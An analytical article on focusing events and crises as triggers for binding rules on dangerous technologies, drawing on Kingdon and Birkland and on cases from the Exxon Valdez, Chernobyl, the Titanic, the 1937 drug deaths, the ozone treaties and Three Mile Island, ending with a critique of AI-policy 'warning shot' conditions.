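# Focusing events and crises as triggers for binding rules on dangerous technologies

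## What focusing events, governance lags and binding rules are

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event, harmful or at least alarming, that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. Oil spills, plane crashes, terrorist attacks and reactor accidents are the usual examples. Political scientists use the term when they study why governments suddenly take up problems they have long neglected. Dangerous technologies often exist for years before any law restrains them. The governance lag is the time between the first demonstration of a technology's danger and a binding rule that covers it. Many people believe that only a disaster or a near-disaster ends this lag.

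The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a textbook case. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Judging how typical that sequence is requires more exact terms, most of which come from research on American domestic politics.

### Three streams and a window

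The term "focusing event" goes back to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn why some issues gained attention and others did not. He drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move largely independently and meet partly by chance. Kingdon's version has three streams.

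The problem stream consists of the problems competing for policymakers' attention. A problem may gain prominence because an indicator such as the crime rate worsens, an evaluation shows that an existing programme is failing, or a focusing event highlights it. The policy stream consists of proposals that circulate among specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, agency planners and interest-group analysts. Kingdon likened this to a primeval soup in which ideas collide, recombine and mostly fade. Specialists draft bills, hold hearings, amend and try again, a process of "softening up" that often takes years. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what the interest groups want, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

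When the three meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which change is possible. In Kingdon's account, the solution is then connected to the problem by policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who have a proposal ready and push it when the moment comes. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, list what these entrepreneurs need: a persuasive story about the problem, a solution that is available before attention turns to the problem, and a moment at which policymakers will listen. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them because attention suddenly shifts to something else.

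In Kingdon's model, a disaster can move a problem up the policy agenda and may shift the national mood, but people still have to draft a law. The model predicts that a disaster will draw a lot of attention but lead to little else if nobody has a workable proposal or the party in power is hostile to regulation.

### Birkland's definition, and why he says "potential"

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on (the CAT scanner came to stand for the rising cost of medicine), or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) argues that only the crisis or disaster is an event, in the sense of having a time and a place. Birkland had already narrowed the term in *After Disaster* (1997), whose five-part definition of a "potential focusing event" has become standard in disaster research.

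A focusing event is sudden. Earthquakes and plane crashes come without warning, and hurricanes come with a few days' warning. A toll that rises gradually does not qualify, nor does a protest rally, because its organisers can plan how to benefit from it.

It is also relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop working as focusing events.

A focusing event does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. This includes near misses, events that could have been catastrophes but were not, such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which by all accounts killed no one.

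A focusing event causes or could cause harm concentrated on a definable area or "community of interest". One air crash draws far more notice than car accidents scattered over many roads and weeks, although flying is statistically safer.

Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. If officials know weeks earlier, they have time to play the matter down or settle it among themselves. An accident that a government conceals does not meet this condition, no matter how many people it kills.

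These conditions are strict. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 fully met only the one about harm.

The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event with these features will move the political agenda. Birkland calls his theory "retrodictive", meaning that an observer learns how focal an event was from what follows, and he has argued that two years is long enough to see it. The word also helps avoid a circular argument. If researchers apply the label only to events that changed the agenda, their finding that focusing events change the agenda is true by definition. A fair test has to start from all the events that met the definition, including those since forgotten. Birkland admits that scholars, himself included, tend to study fields prone to disaster, which may amount to choosing cases by their outcome.

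### How attention fades, and what it leaves behind

Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) explains why policy windows close, using an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, a problem alarms some experts but the public ignores it. The second is "alarmed discovery", often after a dramatic series of events, when the public also becomes euphorically confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people realise what the fix would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored, and by then another issue is usually entering its second stage. In the fifth, the issue receives little attention for a long time, though concern occasionally returns for short periods.

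Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They generally hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. He had poverty and public transport in mind, but a technology with rare accidents also fits the description fairly well. Between accidents, it hurts almost nobody and provides benefits every day, and there is nothing to show on television.

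Downs left unclear whether government acts before or after the public realises what solving the problem would cost. If it acts before, the cycle leaves behind laws and agencies that outlast the alarm. Peters and Hogwood (1985) raised this point in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* and tested the cycle on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in waves, which peaked in different decades for different policy areas. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Some of that increase may only reflect the growth of the federal government over those decades, and reorganising an agency is not the same as creating a legal duty. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the cycle leaves nothing behind once the public loses interest.

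A related theory, punctuated equilibrium, covers long stretches of policy rather than single waves of attention. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, the political scientists who developed it, argue that a small group of agencies, legislators and industry can hold a "policy monopoly" and keep policy stable for decades, until growing negative attention breaks up the group and policy changes in a burst. Civilian nuclear power in the United States is one of their main examples. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting the industry, ran the field with a single joint committee of Congress until a new regulator and several competing committees replaced them in the mid-1970s. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the old arrangement to 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people credit with causing it. A burst of policy change can therefore come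 before the disaster that people think triggered it.

### From event to compliance

A shock is a disaster, attack, scandal or near miss that could act as a focusing event. For it to end a governance lag, five steps must follow: the press and public pay attention, a legislature or diplomatic conference puts the problem on its agenda, that body adopts a rule, the rule enters into force, and those it binds comply. The chance of completing all five is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous steps succeeded. If, purely for illustration, that chance were 70 per cent at every step, 70 per cent of events would get attention, but only about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) would end in compliance.

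Press attention and congressional attention don't always rise together. DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories and entries in the *Congressional Record*, which logs statements on the floor of Congress, for every quarter from 1995 to 2020, and related both counts to the number of people infected in various outbreaks. Cases in the 2014 Ebola epidemic were associated with a significant rise in newspaper stories but not in congressional entries, while the reverse was true for bird flu. An issue can also reach the agenda repeatedly and seldom change policy, as school shootings have shown.

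Entry into force is usually a small step for a national statute, but it can be the hardest step for a treaty. Even after a conference adopts a treaty and governments sign it, it binds no one until enough of them ratify it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it was still not in force a quarter of a century later. A state may also cheat on a treaty it has ratified.

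Most research on focusing events stops well before these last links. Birkland says his 1997 models simply measured the change in the size of the agenda around an event. Kingdon's framework was also a theory of agenda-setting. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reviews its extensions to decisions and implementation, which are mostly about a decade old. *During Disaster* goes one link further and lists the eleven laws on COVID-19 that Congress enacted by the autumn of 2020, but it warns that a new law after an event is not evidence that anyone learned from the event. When this literature finds that disasters have effects, they are usually effects on newspapers and legislatures. Evidence on whether laboratories, armies or companies behaved differently afterwards has to come from case histories.

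### What counts as binding, and as following a shock

A binding rule is a treaty, statute or regulation that creates legal duties for the states, firms or individuals that make, hold or use a technology. Declarations, guidelines and voluntary codes are not binding rules, even if people widely observe them. Statutes that only spend money do not count either, which excludes much of what legislatures do after a disaster. For example, the pandemic laws Congress passed in 2020 mainly funded relief, testing and care, and Congress did not design them to prevent another pandemic. A rule binds only in the jurisdictions it covers, so the governance lag for the same technology can be short in one country and still continuing in a neighbouring one.

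Measuring a lag requires a start date and an end date, and the start date is harder to choose. Investigators traced the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 to an explosion of fuel vapour in a nearly empty tank, a danger familiar enough that designers had considered a system to suppress it in early designs of the Boeing 747. Measuring the lag from the crash rather than from the design stage makes regulators look quick instead of negligent. The sensible start date lies between these dates, when an accident, an experiment or actual use first demonstrates the danger. The lag ends when a binding rule enters into force.

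The adoption date is used to establish whether the rule or the disaster came first. A foresight rule is a binding rule that lawmakers or states adopt before the harm it addresses has occurred on any notable scale. A treaty that governments conclude after a near miss fits this definition but also follows a shock, so researchers who count shock-driven rules against foresight rules need to state how they classify such cases.

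"Following" needs the most care, because the order of events is weak evidence of cause. If shocks struck at random, once every five years on average, and had no influence on law, the chance that a given rule had at least one shock in the *w* years before it would be 1 − e^(−*w*/5). With a two-year limit, a third of all rules would follow a shock by coincidence. With a ten-year limit, 86 per cent would. A short limit does not solve the problem, because treaties can take longer than two years to negotiate and would then be left out even if a disaster had prompted them.

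A rule follows a shock only if its makers adopted it after the shock, it covers the hazard that the shock displayed, and the record of its making (debates, drafts, the preamble) shows that the shock led them to act, to act sooner or to break a deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act meets all three conditions. The new regime for American nuclear power does not follow Three Mile Island, because it was in place before the accident. The rule can be an old idea. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, followed the attacks even though conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years.

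People who have studied the record disagree about how shocks affect rule-making. Some hold that governments adopt binding rules on dangerous technologies only after a disaster forces them to. Others think a shock produces a rule only where somebody has already prepared one. Defenders of foresight maintain that governments can adopt binding rules without a disaster, and have done so. Critics of crisis law-making argue that rules written after a disaster are too closely tailored to it to deal with the next one.

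## The view that governments act only after a disaster

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the idea that disasters produce laws as a commonplace among scholars of regulation. In *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (1995), the lawyers Grumbles and Manley wrote that Congress needs a nudge or a jolt before it responds. Their examples were the toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, which led to the "Superfund" law on contaminated sites; the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which led to an American law on planning for chemical emergencies; and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The strong form of the view holds that without the disaster there would have been no rule.

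### Why harm might have to come first

Suppose a rule on tankers would cost shipowners $50 million a year and remove a 2 per cent annual risk of a spill that does $5 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $100 million a year, twice the cost, but the rule would still be hard to pass. The shipowners know what they would pay and can afford lobbyists. The fishermen and hotel owners who would benefit don't organise, because nobody knows which stretch of coast a spill would hit. Without the rule, a senator who serves one six-year term has about an 11 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁶) of being in office when a spill happens. A senator who backs the rule also gets no credit if it works, because voters don't see the spill it prevented.

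A disaster changes these incentives. The people harmed are now identifiable, and they can testify at hearings and appear on television. Legislators who blocked earlier bills have to explain why. Opponents who could stall a proposal in a subcommittee that few voters follow must now defend themselves in public. In punctuated equilibrium theory, this is how "policy monopolies" break up.

The step about blame is the least reliable. DeLeo and colleagues point out that suddenness can help the people responsible for a problem, because they can attribute the event to chance and say nobody could have foreseen it. Blame should therefore be easiest to assign where there is a long written record of warnings, as there was with oil spills.

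### The *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act

When the Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989, four federal statutes covered oil spills from different sources, each with its own fund. Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, adds a fifth statute, from 1851, which let shipowners limit their liability to the value of the ship after the accident. A wrecked ship could be worth almost nothing, though courts had begun to weaken the limit in pollution cases.

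Congress had been trying to replace this patchwork since 1975. Walter Jones, a North Carolina congressman who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping, described the effort in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989), written while the outcome was still open. He reported that his committee had approved a bill in every Congress from 1975 onwards and that the full House had passed one in five of them. The Senate had twice passed its own bills, but the two chambers had never agreed on a text. The main obstacle was preemption, the question of whether a federal law should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. Supporters wanted one predictable national system, while opponents wanted states to keep laws that were often stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* identifies double hulls as another obstacle. Opponents of double hulls argued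 that water between the two hulls could make a damaged ship unstable, and the shipping industry faced the cost of refitting its fleet.

Several spills larger than the *Exxon Valdez*'s 11 million gallons failed to break this deadlock. The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked at least 125 million gallons starting in June 1979. Location probably mattered more than volume, since the oil from the earlier spills mostly fouled other countries' coasts. Another disaster, Love Canal, set the bill back by turning Congress's attention to hazardous waste. In 1980 negotiators dropped the oil provisions from the resulting law, which also took over the nickname "Superfund". Jones says people had first used that name for the proposed oil fund. These cases are consistent with the view, which claims only that a disaster is necessary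 for a rule.

The votes on preemption show how far opinion moved after March 1989. In June, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to override state liability laws. In November, the full House voted 279 to 143 to preserve the states' right to set stricter rules. George Miller, the California Democrat who led that effort, said afterwards that lawmakers had sided with the environment over the oil companies. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported that the damage in Alaska and the Bush administration's new emphasis on the environment appeared to have weakened the oil industry's influence. The industry's trade association asked the president to veto the bill unless it was changed. *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010) reports that the industry supported the final version by the time both chambers passed it unanimously in 1990. President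 Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, about 17 months after the spill.

The act required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls, with some exceptions, and phased out most single-hulled ones by 2010. Tanker owners had to file plans for a worst-case spill. Spillers became liable for lost earnings and damage to nature as well as cleanup, up to limits that did not apply in cases of gross negligence. The limit for offshore rigs later proved far too low. The act also first authorized spending from a trust fund that Congress had created in 1986. Spills from tankers and barges fell sharply in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service credits this partly to the act, but also to the roughly $3 billion that the *Exxon Valdez* spill cost in cleanup and damage to natural resources. That cost would have frightened other shipowners even without the act.

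A single spill also doesn't fully explain the law. Within months of the Alaska spill, ships had spilled oil in Narragansett Bay, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel, and Jones cited all four spills. DeLeo and colleagues review research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience of a problem rather than after one-off events.

### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

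The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation two days later. No general treaty obliged it to warn anyone. Governments had accepted voluntary guidelines on sharing information about cross-border accidents, but they regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter and had not agreed to binding duties. The obstacle to binding rules was the reluctance of states, whereas in the American cases it was mostly a fight between interest groups.

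Fallout over much of Europe made that position hard to defend. On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, a conference in Vienna adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any countries that may be affected when an accident could send a dangerous release across a border. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident. The companion convention on assistance sets out how a state can ask for help and requires any state that receives a request to decide promptly whether it can help. The first convention entered into force in October 1986 and the second in February 1987.

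The conventions adopted after Chernobyl are the fastest of the standard examples for this view, and they also got through ratification, which holds up many treaties. It was easier to move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the talks, and because the conventions required relatively little and set no rules for how states design or run reactors. Three Mile Island, which did no comparable harm abroad, had led to no such treaty.

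### The *Titanic* and the first SOLAS convention

The *Titanic* complied with British lifeboat rules when it sank on 15 April 1912 with the loss of about 1,500 lives. The rules, dating from 1894, set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, with a top category of "10,000 tons and upwards". The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, had to carry only 16 boats. It carried 20, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible, had been considering adding categories for larger ships since 1911 but had not changed the rules. Officials and shipowners thought that watertight compartments, busy sea lanes and radio made lifeboat seats for everyone unnecessary.

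The *Californian* was close enough to help the *Titanic* but missed its distress calls because the radio operator had gone to bed. In July 1912, Congress amended American radio law to require a constant radio watch on ships carrying 50 or more people. An international conference in London adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking. The convention required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a continuous radio watch on larger passenger ships, and it set up a patrol to report ice in the North Atlantic.

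The First World War then kept the convention from entering into force as planned in 1915. Several countries applied parts of it through their own laws, but no general treaty was in force until 1933, when a second SOLAS convention, adopted in 1929, took effect. The shock quickly produced a text and some national rules, but the governance lag for the treaty as a whole lasted another two decades.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

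In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. It dissolved the drug in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze and did not test the product for safety. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. American law at the time did not require companies to get government approval before selling a new drug.

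A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been before Congress since 1933. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes the years that followed as a battle between interest groups. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to win support for the bill by showing the public how people had been harmed. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, officials assembled an exhibition of products that were legal but harmful, worthless or deceptively packaged, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed people who drank it. The bill still did not pass. These injuries had happened one at a time, while the elixir killed over a hundred people in a single autumn, which is some evidence that the suddenness of harm matters as well as the harm itself.

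Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, well under a year after the deaths. The Act required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also extended federal control to cosmetics and medical devices, and authorised factory inspections. The FDA credits the public outcry with both pushing the bill through Congress and changing its drug provisions.

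### Four kinds of disaster

These cases are famous because laws followed them. Birkland has done the most to test the idea on a wider set of cases. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and concluded that each type of disaster produced its own kind of agenda politics.

Birkland's "political model" attributes the growth in attention after a disaster to five factors. Lecture slides on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare list these as media coverage, the damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many voices join the debate, and the tone of what they say about existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, although both kill people and flatten towns, which suggests that harm is not the main reason disasters draw attention. According to the slides, the fit differs because earthquakes involve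 more politics than hurricanes and the tone of the debate matters more for them.

The contrast between the two technological hazards is sharper. The *Exxon Valdez* spill caused visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock. Three Mile Island had intangible effects, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already taken sides. Birkland found that the accident led to less concrete results. A disaster may do little to change the balance between two camps that have already mobilised, because each can fit the event into its existing argument.

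The simple version of the mechanism explains why a legislature might need a disaster before it acts, but not why similar disasters have such different effects.

### What the view has to prove

The view is right about a particular rule only if, without the disaster, the rule would probably not have appeared or would have appeared much later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the disaster, so the argument has to rest on the situation just before it.

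The oil case fits this view well. *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis of the act, calls a comprehensive law "an unlikely development" before the spill and describes preemption as an insurmountable obstacle. Seven Congresses in a row had failed to pass the bill. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a rough chance of (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or one in nine, that the eighth would pass it. If that chance stayed constant, the average wait would be nine Congresses, or 18 years. This assumes that the attempts were alike, but the Reagan administration had dropped its opposition in 1984, and in 1986 Congress approved a tax to pay for the fund, on condition that it passed the rest of the law by a deadline it later extended to the end of 1990. Without the *Exxon Valdez*, the law would probably have been delayed by several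 years, but it is much harder to argue that it would never have passed. Congress had also written liability rules for the Alaska pipeline in 1973 and for deepwater ports in 1974, before either was in operation, so it could legislate on a source of oil before that source had spilled any.

The drug law supports this view less well. Cavers wrote in his legislative history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, that during the five-year struggle there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. Its supporters feared that it would lack the provisions they thought essential. The deaths may therefore have brought the act forward by only a year or two. Their larger effect was probably on its content, above all the requirement to prove safety before sale. The *Titanic* may have had a similar effect, since Britain was already reviewing its lifeboat requirements but was not close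 to requiring a place for everyone. The voluntary guidelines show that governments had recognised the problem before Chernobyl. The speed of the conventions suggests that the accident saved years of negotiation, though how many is a guess.

Defenders of the view can accept all of this if they claim only that disasters bring rules forward and make them stricter. The claim that governments act *only* after a disaster covers every dangerous technology, so no number of cases like these can establish it. A single binding rule that governments adopted before any disaster, and without a near miss to prompt them, would refute it.

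## The view that a shock works only where a rule is already prepared

Disasters of similar size have had very different effects on the law, and one explanation is that lawmakers were better prepared for some than for others. On this view, a shock speeds up or unblocks work that has already begun. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led quickly to a law because Congress already had a bill. Without a draft, an institution or a technical remedy, a shock brings little more than attention, as Kingdon's model predicts.

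### Birkland's revision

Thomas Birkland has come closer to this view. In his earlier, fairly mechanical theory, a disaster reveals the causes of a problem, officials learn from it that a policy failed, and they repair the policy. In his 2019 paper, he calls that theory "at best incomplete". He now thinks an event can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend, but does not create new policy by itself. It needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, meaning ideas already in circulation.

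Birkland's main example is aviation security after September 11, 2001. The hijackers had carried weapons past airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but it also took up better bomb detectors, tighter checks on airport workers and other measures that specialists had been discussing for years. Birkland found few new ideas in the debate. The timing supports him. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 and created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, but the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004, so most of what was in those laws cannot have come from its findings.

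A prepared idea also has to suit the body that would adopt it. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, bad parenting and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, because the constitution, the gun lobby and local control of schools ruled out most other responses. Birkland expects proposals to multiply just after an event and then thin out, so anyone who starts drafting after the disaster has little time, and opponents of change mostly need to wait.

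These illustrations come from Birkland's earlier research, and he presents his conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. The ozone treaties are a better test because the negotiators left dated drafts from before and after the shock.

### The ozone treaties, in order

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, drift up to the ozone layer, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. They had not measured any ozone loss, but the United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also enacted bans, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen,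 Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took up the question in 1977 and in January 1982 convened a working group to draft a treaty. Three years later the group had a nearly finished framework convention and the fourth revision of a protocol on CFCs. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) prints two rival versions of the protocol's central article. The version Canada presented for a group of six countries let each state choose among options, such as cutting CFC use in spray cans by 80 per cent within four years or cutting all CFC use by 20 per cent. The version from the European Economic Community barred any increase in production capacity and cut spray-can use by 30 per cent from its 1976 level.

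Each camp had already adopted the policy it was asking the other to accept. The American expert objected that Europe's capacity limit was so far above current production that it would not restrict output until serious damage had been done. The European expert answered that the menu amounted to a ban on spray cans and ignored growth in other uses. Both objections had merit. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told the group that since 1976 the use of the two main CFCs had fallen by 51 per cent in spray cans and risen by 56 per cent in other products.

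On 22 March 1985 a conference in Vienna adopted the framework convention without the protocol. The convention obliged its parties to cooperate in research and to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but it did not limit CFCs. In a separate resolution, printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), the conference told UNEP to continue the talks on CFCs and authorised another conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". The British minister Waldegrave (1985) reported this agreement to Parliament on 28 March.

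The shock came in May 1985, when British scientists reported in *Nature* that early-spring ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. Japanese scientists had published low Antarctic readings the year before but, according to Andersen and colleagues, did not see their significance or take them to policymakers. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, held press conferences and blamed CFCs. The different reception of the two reports suggests that even the shock depended on someone being ready to explain the findings.

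Talks on the protocol resumed in late 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halved it in steps before the end of the century. The Vienna Convention is a foresight rule, since Tolba had told the negotiators that measurements did not yet show a significant loss of ozone that could be attributed to people. Whether the Montreal Protocol is also a foresight rule depends on what the discovery of the ozone hole changed.

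### What the hole changed

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the discovery of the ozone hole changed little before the Montreal Protocol was signed. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that most scientists had treated the hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. He said the treaty "was not a response to harmful developments or events". Benedick had first-hand knowledge of the talks, but he also had a reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, likewise says the paper by Farman's British team had a negligible effect on the talks, and gives more weight to American regulation and to UNEP. His account is less reliable on the science, because it also states that the team had proved Molina and Rowland's hypothesis in 1985, when they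 had shown that ozone was disappearing but not why.

On the other side, Grundmann argues in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that the ozone hole completely changed how people saw the problem and influenced the talks, even though it was not officially on the agenda. Much of his evidence concerns DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, the company promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. In 1986 it signalled that it would no longer oppose international controls, a change Grundmann attributes to the hole. Militello explains American industry's change of position that year by other motives, including bad publicity and the hope that a treaty would be milder than domestic law. An abstract of *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* lists the hole as one source of public concern, along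 with the fear of skin cancer.

The ozone hole cannot explain why governments met in 1987, because they had set that year as their target two months before anyone outside a few research teams knew of the hole. It could help explain why they agreed to such deep cuts. In January 1985 the strictest cut to total CFC use under discussion was 20 per cent, and the Montreal Protocol required 50. Between those dates the hole became known, DuPont changed its position, a large new scientific assessment appeared, and the United States proposed cuts that would eventually approach elimination. The hole may have contributed to several of the other changes. It also made an earlier warning easier to believe. In January 1985 the American expert had told the working group that ozone might fall abruptly once chlorine passed a critical level, and the collapse over Antarctica was roughly that kind of fall.

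The preparation saved time. The working group first met five years and eight months before the signing in Montreal. Had governments started from nothing in May 1985 and worked at the same pace, they would have signed in January 1991. Alarm would probably have made them faster, but they would still have had to find a forum, agree on the science and learn each other's objections. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* similarly credits the Vienna resolution with making quick action possible once the hole was known.

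The ozone hole probably had its largest effect after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and related gases had caused the losses over Antarctica, and that ozone had also thinned over the populated north. According to UNEP, most states were in no rush to ratify the earlier Vienna Convention, which took three and a half years to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol took less than 16 months, although the two treaties had different thresholds for entry into force. In 1990 its parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. The protocol already provided for regular reviews of its limits, so the parties could respond to the new evidence quickly with an amendment instead of spending another decade on drafting.

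### Three Mile Island and the inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island plant, made worse by faulty equipment and operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor's fuel. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American regulator tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. That December, the power companies set up their own organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

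INPO writes standards for running a plant, inspects each member's plants against them, and shares the results among the companies. The head of a badly run company therefore has to face the heads of the others, who know that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. The system is demanding but voluntary, so INPO's standards are not binding rules.

No treaty followed the accident. Foreign governments asked for reports and sent observers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its voluntary safety standards. From 1982 it also sent teams to review plants when governments invited them. The accident had exposed mistakes by American operators and an American regulator, which the United States could correct without any other country's consent.

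Opponents of regulation can also have an interpretation of a shock ready, as the nuclear industry did for Three Mile Island. Birkland found that oil companies appeared before Congress less often after the *Exxon Valdez* spill than before it, and avoided mentioning the ship when they did appear. Nuclear companies were much more willing to testify about Three Mile Island, arguing that the backup systems had worked and that the accident was a success for safety. The lack of visible damage made this argument easier to make.

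The explosion at Chernobyl seven years later led to much wider use of INPO's method. Nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 and modelled its inspections by fellow operators on INPO's. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, but the international agency had issued voluntary guidelines after it, and governments based the two conventions of 1986 largely on those guidelines.

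This sequence fits the view well but does not prove it. Between 1979 and 1986, the world acquired guidelines and a model for inspections. Chernobyl was also far worse than Three Mile Island, and its fallout crossed borders. Either difference could explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties, and two accidents are too few to show which one does.

### Five conditions

People who work on AI policy have taken an interest in these cases because many of them expect a "warning shot", an event that makes an extreme future risk credible without being the catastrophe itself. Some of them have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to learn when such events lead to international agreements. They propose five conditions that should already be in place:

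- **Existing institutions:** a body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing can bring states together and draft a text quickly.
- **Clear attribution:** there is little doubt about what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm:** the damage directly affects several countries.
- **Aligned politics:** the interests of the main governments do not pull them apart.
- **Available solutions:** a technical or legal remedy is ready for use.

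The ozone case, the supposed model of success, met these conditions only in part. Attribution was still unclear in September 1987, since the panel that settled it reported six months later. Substitutes were not fully available either. Andersen and colleagues describe a team of experts from five countries that was still identifying alternatives to CFCs in 1987 and expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much. According to Militello, American officials thought manufacturers would not resume serious research into substitutes until they expected a steep fall in CFC production. By that reasoning, the treaty had to come before the substitutes. The politics were hardly aligned, since the European Community opposed deep cuts and members of the Reagan administration were fighting each other.

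Other cases also suggest that governments can reach agreement after a shock without an existing institution or a clear account of its cause, though both probably help. No permanent international body for shipping existed when the *Titanic* sank, but governments still agreed on the first SOLAS convention. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 while still disputing how COVID-19 had begun.

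The method is weaker than the individual judgments. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of them. The researchers picked well-documented events that people in AI policy already liked to cite, and they already knew the outcomes when they judged which conditions had been present. This makes it easy to find conditions that match the outcomes by coincidence. If someone examined 30 features of four shocks, two of which led to a treaty, and a coin toss determined whether each feature was present, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in both successes and neither failure. On average, about two of the 30 would fit perfectly by luck.

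The "aligned politics" condition is also circular if the best evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they signed a treaty. A fair test would involve scoring each new shock on all five conditions soon after it happened, then checking several years later whether binding rules followed. The list's proponents do not offer it as a tool for prediction, and it is more useful as a reminder of what can be put in place before a shock.

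### Drafts that nobody uses

People who stress shocks reasonably reply that preparation is common but rarely enough. The oil spill bill went through seven Congresses without becoming law. Governments had drafts of a nuclear test ban before October 1962. The CFC protocol was in its fourth revision when the Vienna conference left it out, and its central article was still in dispute despite the drafting.

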